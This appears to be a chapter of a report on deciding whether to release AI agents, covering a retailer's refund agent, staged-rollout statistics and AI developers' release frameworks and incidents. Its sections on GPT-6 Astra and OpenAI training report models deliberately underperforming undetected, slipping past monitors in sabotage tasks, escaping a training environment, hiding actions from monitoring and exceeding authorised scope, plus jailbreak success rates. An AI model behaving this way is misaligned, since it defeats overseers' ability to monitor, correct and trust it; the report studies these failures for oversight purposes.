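| Acting under caps | How customers react, including those who try to cheat | The retailer up to its cap, and customers whose data leaks | A clean run under the stopping rule, with the upper limits shown to the approver |
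| Acting freely within its permissions | Rare and slow failures | The same people, in much larger numbers | Renewal on new evidence, or withdrawal |

Running the agent unseen beside staff, often called shadow mode, produces evidence quickly because the agent can see all 2,000 requests a day without deciding any of them. If it drafted no disclosures in 30,000 requests over 15 days, that would support an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the rate of drafted disclosures. Staff would need about 500 hours to read that many drafts at one minute each, so the retailer might have to rely on a grader and check a sample. Qi and colleagues recommend blocking every outside effect at this stage and adding the failures it reveals to the replay tests.

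Neither shadow mode nor replay shows how a customer would have answered the agent, because the customer's second message responds to what a member of staff wrote. Both stages therefore test opening replies well, but they are a poor test of how the agent handles long disputes.

In the suggesting stage, the agent drafts a decision and a person sends it. Staff may start approving drafts without checking them, much as the Uber driver stopped watching the road. The retailer can measure this by planting 100 wrong suggestions among the real ones. If staff catch only 80, a low rate of errors reaching customers would be better evidence that the agent drafts well than that the check works. The test also shows how far the retailer can rely on staff to find disclosures in transcripts later.

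### Working out the stopping rule

The draft acceptance gave the agent 100 requests a day for 30 days. Suppose the retailer chooses 200 a day for 15 days instead, which is the same 3,000 requests in half the time. It will stop at the first confirmed disclosure. If the agent discloses data in a share *p* of requests, and requests are independent, then over *n* requests

chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

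| True disclosure rate | After 1 day | After 5 days | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |

An agent that leaks once in 1,000 requests will almost certainly trigger the rule, while one that meets the retailer's target of one in 100,000 rarely will. The rule will probably miss an agent that leaks once in 10,000 requests, ten times the target, which has a 74% chance of finishing without a leak.

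If a disclosure does occur, the retailer should take it seriously rather than call it a one-off and carry on, even if it had been confident that disclosures were rare. Suppose that before the release it was 90% sure the rate was one in 100,000, and thought the only alternative was one in 1,000. After a run with at least one disclosure, it should raise the chance of the higher rate from 10% to about 78%.

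All these percentages assume that staff find every disclosure. If they find half, the chance of catching the agent that leaks once in 1,000 requests falls from 95% to 78%, and the retailer needs 30 days to get back to 95%. Staff also need to review transcripts promptly, because if nobody reads Friday's until Monday, the agent may handle another 600 requests in the meantime. The retailer should pause the agent as soon as anyone suspects a disclosure, then check whether one occurred. A false alarm only creates some extra work for staff, provided the retailer still employs enough of them to take over.

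The draft sets a limit of 50 wrong refunds. An agent that makes wrong refunds on 1% of requests would make about 30 in 3,000 requests, and has only about one chance in 2,000 of reaching 50. At 2%, it would reach the limit about 92% of the time. The retailer can check the total every day without adding false alarms, as repeated looks do in drug trials, because a running count that reaches 50 can't fall back below it. But an agent at 1.5%, which is over the retailer's tolerance, would reach the limit only about a quarter of the time. The limit can stop a release that is going badly, but the retailer still needs the measured error rate to decide whether the agent is good enough.

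Fifteen clean days would still be consistent with two disclosures a day at full volume, so the retailer should expand gradually. One rule is to let each new stage handle no more requests than all the earlier live stages together. The next stage would handle up to 3,000 requests and the one after that up to 6,000. If those earlier stages were all clean, their evidence rules out an expected total of more than three disclosures in the next stage, however large it is. Seven doublings would take the total from 3,000 past the 300,000 clean requests needed to support the target, though the last few would take months even at full volume.

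### Published release criteria

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up a consensus on AI safety research and ten principles for managing AI agents. One principle is that the criteria for release should depend on the agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its work. The organisation using an agent should decide in advance when to expand or restrict its autonomy, and independent evaluators should check that the agent meets the criteria. The principles set no numerical limits.

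Qi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb for safety-critical uses, that catastrophic events should occur in fewer than 0.1% of runs on a set of high-risk test scenarios. They say that many teams use limits this low, but they don't show that the figure is safe for any particular job. They also want the rate at which agents break hard rules, such as permission limits, to be close to zero.

The effect of the 0.1% limit depends on which requests the retailer counts. One disclosure in every 1,000 ordinary requests would be 100 times the retailer's target. But if the high-risk scenarios are requests that quote somebody else's order number, and these make up one in 1,000 real requests, the same limit allows only one disclosure by that route in a million requests. A vendor that reports a catastrophic event rate below 0.1% should therefore report how it chose the scenarios and how common they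 are in real use. It would need about 3,000 runs without a catastrophic event to support the figure.

Huo and colleagues offer a checklist instead of limits. Before release, an organisation should study the failures most likely in its own field, set acceptance criteria, test the whole process in a realistic setting and decide which actions need human approval. This suits the retailer, which knows its refund policy better than any outside author. But a team could answer yes to every question with very lenient criteria, so an approver needs to see the criteria and the results.

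The three approaches also handle failures during use differently. Qi and colleagues recommend automatically returning to the previous version when a limited release breaks a rule. The Singapore principles add that people must be able to stop an agent and reverse its actions through controls the agent can't alter. Huo and colleagues suggest trying to repair a failed task, for example by asking the agent to reflect and try again, before rolling back or calling in a person. That may be sensible when the agent has misread an order date, but it would be a mistake after a data disclosure, because a second attempt can't retrieve the data and might reveal more.

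### When staging fails

Staging limits how many people a failure reaches, but not how badly it hurts each one. A limited release is a poor way to learn about irreversible harm, since the first evidence may be the harm itself. The retailer should test for such failures as much as it can in the stages where the agent can't contact anyone, and use the live stage to confirm that the failure rate is as low as it already has good reason to expect.

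Some failures, such as the organised fraud that worries the fraud team, take longer to appear than the stage lasts. A stage that excludes difficult customers will also look safe, which is why the draft acceptance specifies that requests be picked at random. OpenAI's limited internal use of its long-running model worked well partly because somebody was watching whole sessions and the failures appeared within them. If harm appears only weeks later, in bank records or complaints, the retailer needs to wait for that evidence before it expands the release.

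A change during the trial can undo much of the trial's value. Suppose the vendor updates the model after eight of the 15 days. The first 1,600 clean requests came from the old configuration, and the remaining 1,400 support only a weaker limit of about one disclosure in 470 requests. The retailer can use its contract to require notice of updates, or it can fix the model version for the length of the trial.

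Some agents change without a vendor update because they store lessons from earlier tasks and use them later. Huo and colleagues recommend accumulating these lessons after release, but they also ask who will audit an agent that changes its own behaviour, and do not settle the question. The Singapore principles call for monitoring that is independent of the agent, and for saved copies of its memory that staff can restore. The simplest choice for a trial is to switch this learning off.

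It is harder to get consent from everyone a release might harm. People in a drug trial normally agree to take part after doctors explain the risks, and an ethics committee reviews the plan, but nobody asks pedestrians whether they agree to share the road with a driverless car. In California, a public body decided for them by issuing permits, which it could withdraw, as it did with Cruise. The retailer's button for transferring a customer to a person does not protect a neighbour whose order number that customer types in. Restricting a powerful model such as GPT-6 Astra to chosen users leaves the same gap, because the people those users might harm still have no say.

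## How AI developers decide on release

Before a retailer can test a refund agent, the company that built the underlying model has made its own release decision. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted the model's strongest cyber functions. It held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

### Who has the final say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger and also needs safeguards during development.

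At OpenAI, staff compile test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, reads the reports and recommends releasing the model, testing further or adding safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse that decision.

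The chief executive or his designate appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Company leaders can decide without the group, so in the terms of the retailer's draft acceptance, it can object to a release but not block it. The board committee can block a release, but the framework doesn't require its approval beforehand.

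This arrangement makes one person clearly responsible, but the chief executive also answers for revenue and launch dates. For that reason, the US military standard assigns the acceptance of high risks to someone above the programme manager. OpenAI has no executive above the chief executive who could take that decision.

A model must also pass two safety reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November 2026, one before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, so it is unclear how many decisions reach either body.

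OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, adds a written justification for accepting a model's risk. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the expiry date and stopping rule in the retailer's draft, and the page listing them would be the most useful one for a customer to see.

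Anthropic bases its release decisions on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, relies on risk reports about its models and roadmaps of planned safety work. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such pledges had been common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, listed conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies shared.

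OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

The argument for such clauses is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave development to careless ones without making anyone safer. But every developer can make this argument about the others, in which case none of them stops. OpenAI's conditions partly address this, because a public announcement gives outsiders something to check. A "significant lead" is harder to verify, because a company knows little about its competitors' unreleased models.

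The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, and before some large-scale internal uses. An internal governance body reviews the case. But the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case found that outsiders cannot tell from a published procedure alone whether a company followed it.

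### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. The 2025 edition describes safeguards and security controls only for the High level, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described revising the framework as future work. OpenAI applied stricter controls that month, but the framework had no Critical standard for outsiders to compare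 them with.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and gave its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, staff built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

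A few successes like these are enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. The safeguards are harder to assess, because OpenAI has to show that failures will be rare. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also screens requests with classifiers and looks for abuse afterwards, but *Path to Astra* gives no figure for how often an attacker would get past all these safeguards.

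OpenAI also cited Astra's clean result in the test based on the Hugging Face incident. The company reported Sol's rate of overstepping as 56% on 1 September and as 48% in its launch announcement two days later. An approver who receives two such figures from a vendor should ask what changed between them.

OpenAI disclosed on launch day, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that Astra was following instructions, and that it broke restrictions less often than Sol in the company's other tests. But monitoring is meant to catch a model that misbehaves without instructions, and such a model might also hide its misbehavior.

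OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It presented this as the company's belief ("we believe") and did not name the person who had accepted the risk. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. It kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

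OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own vulnerabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). If attackers have other capable models, delaying defenders could leave some systems exposed for longer.

Evidence determined how Astra was rated and led OpenAI to restrict it. Releasing it still required judgement, because the published results can't be used to calculate the residual risk.

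### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November post, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

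Test evidence appears to have decided this case. That counts in OpenAI's favour, since a process that never stops a release would resemble the retailer's file of 40 approvals and no refusals. The decision would be more convincing if outsiders knew the pass mark and when OpenAI set it. The news came about a week after one of the company's models escaped its training environment, so managers may also have become more cautious.

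### Training paused and resumed

OpenAI had already paused some training in the summer, after the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, citing the break-in and early evidence about Astra's cyber skills. It also disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It then required monitoring for all such training and testing of models at Sol's level or above. The monitoring was estimated to need about 20% as much computing as the work it covered.

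On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI therefore paused in response to an incident, although its new monitoring let it react while the run was still going.

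OpenAI used the pause to cut its training environment off from the live internet and have teams of AI agents try to break out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on 1 October. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

The search gave OpenAI some evidence for restarting, but finding and fixing flaws doesn't show how many are left. One way to estimate that is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. If the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, then

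estimated total = *a* × *b* / *c*.

If two teams each find ten flaws and five are the same, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 15 different flaws, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two teams built from the same model would probably miss the same hard-to-find flaws, which would make the estimate too low. Somebody at OpenAI still had to judge that the agents had searched long enough.

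In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of being told to. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and that all jobs lose access to their models if Control Room fails. The 35 seconds do not include any delay before the instruction is given. In September, 18 minutes passed before anyone began to review an alert.

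Eighteen minutes may be fast enough for some attacks. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In the original incident, the agents took more than 30 additional hours to breach Hugging Face. But an agent that already had a stolen password might need only a minute.

### Why internal use gets less scrutiny

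OpenAI's staff use a model before its customers do, under looser published rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to an agent used only inside the company if it substantially advances what AI can do. For a model at the High cyber level, OpenAI must have safeguards against malicious users before external release. Before internal use, it needs safeguards only against the model's own misbehaviour, and only if the use is large-scale.

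Some reasons for the difference are good. A developer knows who its staff are, can watch what they do with a model, and can withdraw it without breaking a customer's service. Other reasons are less reassuring. Delaying internal use slows the developer's own research. System cards usually appear only when a model goes on sale, so outsiders have little to examine while staff are using it.

Internal models can also have wider access than a customer would give them. OpenAI's employees can connect a model to the internet, the company's Slack, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models at the earlier research stage may not have finished their safety training. The Hugging Face break-in and the September escape both happened in research environments, so a check before sale would not have stopped either.

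OpenAI has since narrowed the gap. It now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it, according to its *Safety overview*, and it monitors all internal uses that involve tools. A test that can block a model is better than a review that managers can overrule, provided those managers can't also change the pass mark.

A retailer could make the same mistake by skipping the approval for a staff pilot because it is "internal". An agent that only employees use can still open customers' records.

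### Outside checks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of company frameworks. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria in four areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among the 12 could have scored 52%, so a lack of known methods doesn't fully explain the low scores.

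The ratings cover only written policies, and they predate both Anthropic's version 3.0 and the changes OpenAI made after the summer of 2026.

METR and Redwood Research examined the working system. In a pilot review published on 22 October 2026, they reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

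The findings also affect how to interpret OpenAI's own monitoring statistics. If agents can hide some of their actions, the count of flagged behaviour may be low partly because the monitor missed some of it. The review could establish that agents were able to hide actions, but not how often they had done so.

In November, OpenAI let in four outside organisations, including Apollo Research. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

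Critics think the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Slack messages would help an assessor find warnings that never reached a formal report, like those OpenAI's staff had before the Hugging Face break-in. The assessors can still test a specific claim about a model without access to Slack. OpenAI's framework leaves the release decision with the chief executive, whatever the assessors find.

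California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act adds some disclosure by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials can learn about decisions that customers and the public rarely see.

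The California act does not require an independent audit of the framework. A developer can comply by setting itself a modest standard and meeting it, although publishing the standard makes it easier to criticise. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The EU code goes further than California's act by asking for acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but it lets developers write the criteria.

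### What a buyer can take from the developer's evidence

A developer deciding on release considers much larger harms than the retailer does. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold, which includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The refund agent could pay out £400,000 in a day and disclose a customer's address and still be far below both thresholds. The retailer can therefore learn almost nothing about refunds from a finding that Astra's safeguards are sufficient.

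Other parts of the evidence are more relevant. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra resists prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads) significantly better than Sol. In simulated workplaces, Astra was also significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. These results are good reasons to prefer Astra to Sol for an agent that reads strangers' messages, but they only compare the two models and don't show whether Astra meets the retailer's target for leaks. If one model leaks once in 1,000 requests, a model that leaks a tenth as often still leaks once in 10,000, which is ten times the rate the target allows.

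| Developer's evidence | What the retailer can use it for | What the retailer still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with an older model | Choosing between models | The failure rate with its own tools, policy and customers |
| Ratings of dangerous abilities | Deciding which systems to keep out of the agent's reach | That the blocks on access work |
| Refusal and monitoring results | An extra layer of protection | Whether that layer notices a disclosure, which can look like an ordinary reply |
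| Published failures and limitations | Writing new test cases | How often those failures occur in refund work |

The buyer also has to check which configuration produced each result. The exploit results in *Path to Astra* come from a version with special cyber access, and the test based on the Hugging Face incident ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Neither configuration is the product a retailer would connect to its payment system.

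OpenAI's safeguards can cause failures in the buyer's process. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing. If the buyer's own software is calling the model, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. If it wrongly stopped one refund request in 1,000, the retailer would have two interrupted cases a day. A badly designed agent might pay a customer, stop before recording the payment, and pay again when it restarts. The retailer should deliberately interrupt the agent at each step and check that every interrupted case reaches staff and no customer is paid twice.

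OpenAI also plans to keep adjusting these safeguards, so the agent's behaviour could change while the model's name and version stay the same. As well as requiring notice of changes, the retailer can rerun a small fixed set of requests each day to catch unannounced ones. It can also ask under what conditions OpenAI's justification for the release would no longer hold. If the vendor refuses to share these conditions, the retailer's risk acceptance should list them as missing evidence.

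## Choosing between refusing, testing, limiting and accepting

The retailer can refuse the refund agent, test it further, release it within limits, or accept the remaining risk and release it in full. Health services choose between similar options when a new treatment has little evidence behind it. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) sets out seven questions for deciding whether to reject a treatment, allow it only in research, approve it while research continues, or simply approve it.

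### Five questions in order

For an AI agent, five questions narrow the choice.

1. Can anyone undo the worst outcome? If so, and the organisation can afford to, it can weigh gains against losses in the ordinary way.
2. Who bears it? An organisation may gamble with its own money, but it needs a better reason to gamble with other people's privacy or safety.
3. Can the organisation get the missing evidence, and at what cost? If an affordable test could change the decision, it should run the test.
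4. Can it cap the exposure? If only real use can supply the evidence, it should release the agent within a cap that holds even when the agent misbehaves.
5. What does delay cost, and whom? A heavy cost to the people at risk is a reason to test faster, or to start a limited release sooner.

Full acceptance makes sense only if no feasible test would change the decision and the remaining harm is tolerable for the people who bear it. If the organisation can neither test for a serious harm nor limit it, it should refuse to release the agent.

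The first question also applies to the organisation's own commitments. Claxton and colleagues argue that a health service should sometimes hold back a treatment that looks worthwhile on average, because approving it would commit money that nobody could recover if the evidence turned out badly. A retailer that dismisses its refund staff on release day is in the same position, because switching off the agent will not bring back the old process. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), on AI in public services, observes that basic questions often come up only after a pilot has started, when reversing it is politically difficult. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and exposure may also be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the start.

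Claxton and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a health service may approve a treatment it expects to be poor value if only wide use can produce the evidence and that evidence is worth more than the losses in the meantime. The retailer might accept a small loss on a capped release to learn how its agent deals with customers' own AI agents, since it has no records of such conversations to test with.

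If losses are acceptable under a cap on volume, that finding applies only at the capped volume. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the invented example of a refund agent that attempts an unsafe payment in 1% of cases. Each unsafe payment loses $200, and the firm will tolerate losses of $300,000 a year. At 300 cases a day, the expected annual loss is $219,000 without any controls. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, it is $1.2 million, so controls have to stop 75% of the unsafe payments. Staff who can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe payments they see would stop only 31%. A pilot at 300 cases a day would therefore have stayed within the limit without showing that the controls were strong enough for expansion.

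### Answers that rule out acceptance

Some answers should prevent anyone from signing a full acceptance, however large the expected gain:

- The use is unlawful, or nobody involved has the authority to accept the risk.
- The worst outcome would do grave and permanent harm to people outside the organisation, and nothing limits how many it could reach.
- A cheap test could reveal a serious failure, and nobody has run it.
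- Nobody would notice the failure, or nobody could stop the agent in time.

None of these has to end the project. The retailer can run the 300 trials with shared accounts, or restrict what the agent can see, and then ask again.

Srivastava's framework has similar grounds for refusing release. One is that the agent would handle payment card data without a lawful basis. Another is that its expected loss exceeds a set limit, however large the projected profit. In the invented example, the most valuable design would be worth about $2.01 million a year, but its expected loss of $333,000 is 11% over the limit. Cutting the volume to 1,400 cases a day brings the loss within the limit, at $284,000, and reduces the value to $1.71 million.

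Complying this way costs the firm about $298,000 in value, net of losses, and reduces its expected losses by only $49,000. If the firm bears those losses itself, it would do better to improve the automated check or reconsider the limit. A rigid limit is easier to defend when outsiders bear the harm, because the firm would otherwise be trading their losses for its own gains. The thresholds in the framework are Srivastava's own, and nobody has tested them in a real organisation.

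Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole AI system unacceptable. For the refund agent, at least an unacceptable risk of disclosing customer data should, because fewer wrong refunds would not help a customer whose address has leaked.

### The refund agent over 90 days

Suppose the retailer could release the agent for 90 days at full volume, which is 180,000 requests. The agent saves £1 on each request it handles. The retailer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is good and discloses data once in 100,000 requests, and a 20% chance that it is bad and does so once in 1,000. This example excludes wrong refunds.

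| | Good agent | Bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 80% | 20% |
| Disclosures in 90 days | 1.8 | 180 |
| Savings | £180,000 | £180,000 |
| Cost of disclosures | £9,000 | £900,000 |
| Result | £171,000 gain | £720,000 loss |

The expected value of a choice is the average of its results, weighted by their chances. For immediate release it is

0.8 × £171,000 − 0.2 × £720,000 = −£7,200.

Refusing is worth nothing, so it is slightly better than immediate release.

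The retailer could instead spend £10,000 on a test of 3,000 representative cases and release the agent only if none produces a disclosure. A good agent passes about 97% of the time and a bad one about 5%. The expected value is then

0.8 × 0.970 × £171,000 − 0.2 × 0.0497 × £720,000 − £10,000 ≈ £116,000.

A clean result also cuts the chance that the agent is bad from 20% to about 1.3%. That figure holds only if there are just two possible agents, because 3,000 clean trials can't by themselves rule out any rate below one in 1,000.

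The agent might actually leak data once in 10,000 requests. It would then have a 74% chance of passing the test, and if released it would disclose the data of about 18 customers over the 90 days. The retailer would still gain £90,000. At £1 saved per request and £5,000 lost per disclosure, it breaks even at one disclosure in 5,000 requests, which is 20 times its own target rate. The retailer therefore has to keep the target as a separate requirement, because a release can be profitable without meeting it.

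### When the best choice changes

The 20% is a guess, and the test may be less realistic than it looks, so the next table varies both. The weak test can reveal only one leak in ten, as would happen if the agent recognised 90% of the test cases as tests and behaved perfectly on those.

| Chance that the agent is bad | Release now | Realistic test first | Weak test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £162,000 | £154,000 | £153,000 |
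| 5% | £126,000 | £146,000 | £125,000 |
| 20% | −£7,000 | £116,000 | £20,000 |
| 50% | −£275,000 | £55,000 | −£191,000 |
| 80% | −£542,000 | −£5,000 | −£403,000 |

With a realistic test, the retailer should test first if the chance of a bad agent is between about 2% and 77%. Below that range it should release immediately, and above it, it should refuse. Because the range is so wide, the retailer needs only a rough estimate of that chance. With the weak test, the range shrinks to between about 6% and 23%, so the estimate has to be fairly accurate.

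At 20%, the test is worth running unless fewer than about one leak in 23 can show up. But the calculation would favour release after a clean result on the weak test, even though that result still leaves a 16% chance that the agent is bad.

The first calculation also assumes that a bad agent runs for 90 days without being stopped. Suppose instead that staff find every disclosure and switch the agent off at the tenth, which a bad agent would reach in about five days. The bad case then costs £40,000, and immediate release gains £129,000 on average, compared with £122,000 for testing first under the same stopping rule.

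The retailer would therefore make about £6,400 more by skipping the test, but about two more customers would have their data disclosed. If each disclosure costs the customer more than about £3,300, on top of the £5,000 it costs the retailer, testing is better for the retailer and its customers combined. So the retailer has to determine who bears the harm before it compares profits.

### What information is worth

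Economists call this kind of calculation value-of-information analysis. If the retailer knew for certain which agent it had, it would release the good one and refuse the bad one, for an expected gain of £136,800. Because its best choice without any information is worth nothing, £136,800 is the expected value of perfect information, and no study of this question can be worth more. The expected value of sample information depends on the particular test. For the 3,000-case test, it is £125,600 before subtracting the test's cost, or 92% of the maximum.

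Health economists use the method to decide whether more research on a treatment is worthwhile. Ciani, Epstein and colleagues (2018) applied it in *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* to a stent for complex aneurysms, which are bulges in the body's main artery. Compared with open surgery, the stent cost about £74,600 for each extra year of healthy life, well above the £20,000 to £30,000 that the UK's National Health Service normally accepts. But the evidence was poor, so the estimate could have been wrong.

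Perfect information would have been worth £11.2 million over ten years at the £20,000 threshold. That was too little to justify a large, lengthy trial, because few patients need the operation. About 92% of the value came from resolving uncertainty about how many patients die during or soon after surgery, which a short trial or a careful observational study might settle. Ciani and colleagues concluded that these factors favoured allowing the stent only in research. The retailer can apply the same reasoning and skip a general evaluation when its decision depends almost entirely on disclosures.

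Many organisations don't go this far. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, wrote that funders mostly set research priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a systematic review, found no study that had calculated the value of a specific research design, though analysts had estimated what certainty would be worth.

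Information is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. One version of Srivastava's refund agent pays a refund only after a person approves it. A $140,000 pilot of this version appears to offer information worth $335,000, but the proposed expansion would break the framework's risk rules whatever the pilot found, so Srivastava recommends redesigning the proposal before paying for a pilot. A live pilot of a fully automatic version would cost $200,000, which is more than twice what even perfect information would be worth (less than $89,000).

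Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, reach the same conclusion for agents already in use. In their model, evaluation has no value if the firm can't act on the results. They also used scores from 2,611 real sessions to study an agent that conducts job interviews. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about its reliability had grown as large as the biggest difference they had seen between versions. The estimate is imprecise and comes from a single agent, but it suggests the retailer shouldn't rely on one test for the whole 90 days.

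Marks can mislead because reviewers may score the same work differently. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent improved over five months. If the retailer changes its reviewers between tests, the old and new reviewers should mark some of the same conversations.

### When the probabilities are guesses

A critic of expected value can fairly object that the 80% and 20% are invented. Immediate release breaks even when the chance of a bad agent is 19.2%, and nobody can tell a 19% chance from a 20% chance. The average also obscures what happens to people. If the agent is bad, 180 customers have their data disclosed and get none of the benefits a good agent would have brought. When the harm is permanent and nobody can justify the odds, the critic would take a precautionary approach and have the organisation protect against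 the worst case first.

But taken literally, that rule would never allow a release. Even 300,000 clean trials leave some chance that the agent is bad, so refusing would always have the best worst case. Refusing also involves a guess about the odds, because a retailer that rejects both the realistic test and the release is acting as if the chance of a bad agent were above 77%.

The retailer can compare its choices without assuming how likely the agent is to be good. Compared with the best choice in each case, refusing costs £171,000 if the agent is good, and releasing immediately costs £720,000 if it is bad. Testing first costs an average of about £15,000 if the agent is good and £46,000 if it is bad. Testing therefore has the smallest worst-case regret, so someone who distrusts the 80% can still choose it.

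*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) goes further and argues that an uncertain risk is preferable to a well-known one of the same average size, provided the decision-maker can learn and change course. For example, the refund agent's average leak rate is about one in 4,800 requests. An agent known to leak at that rate would lose money, and no test could change that. The refund agent's true rate is uncertain, and it has an 80% chance of leaking much less often, so it is worth investigating.

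This argument works only if the learning comes early and with little harm. It does not support releasing an agent whose first failure could be catastrophic, or whose failures nobody would see. The case for precaution is also stronger when nobody has described the danger, because these calculations then leave it out. In that case, a firm limit on what the agent can reach will help more than a better estimate of the odds.

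### The harm done by delay

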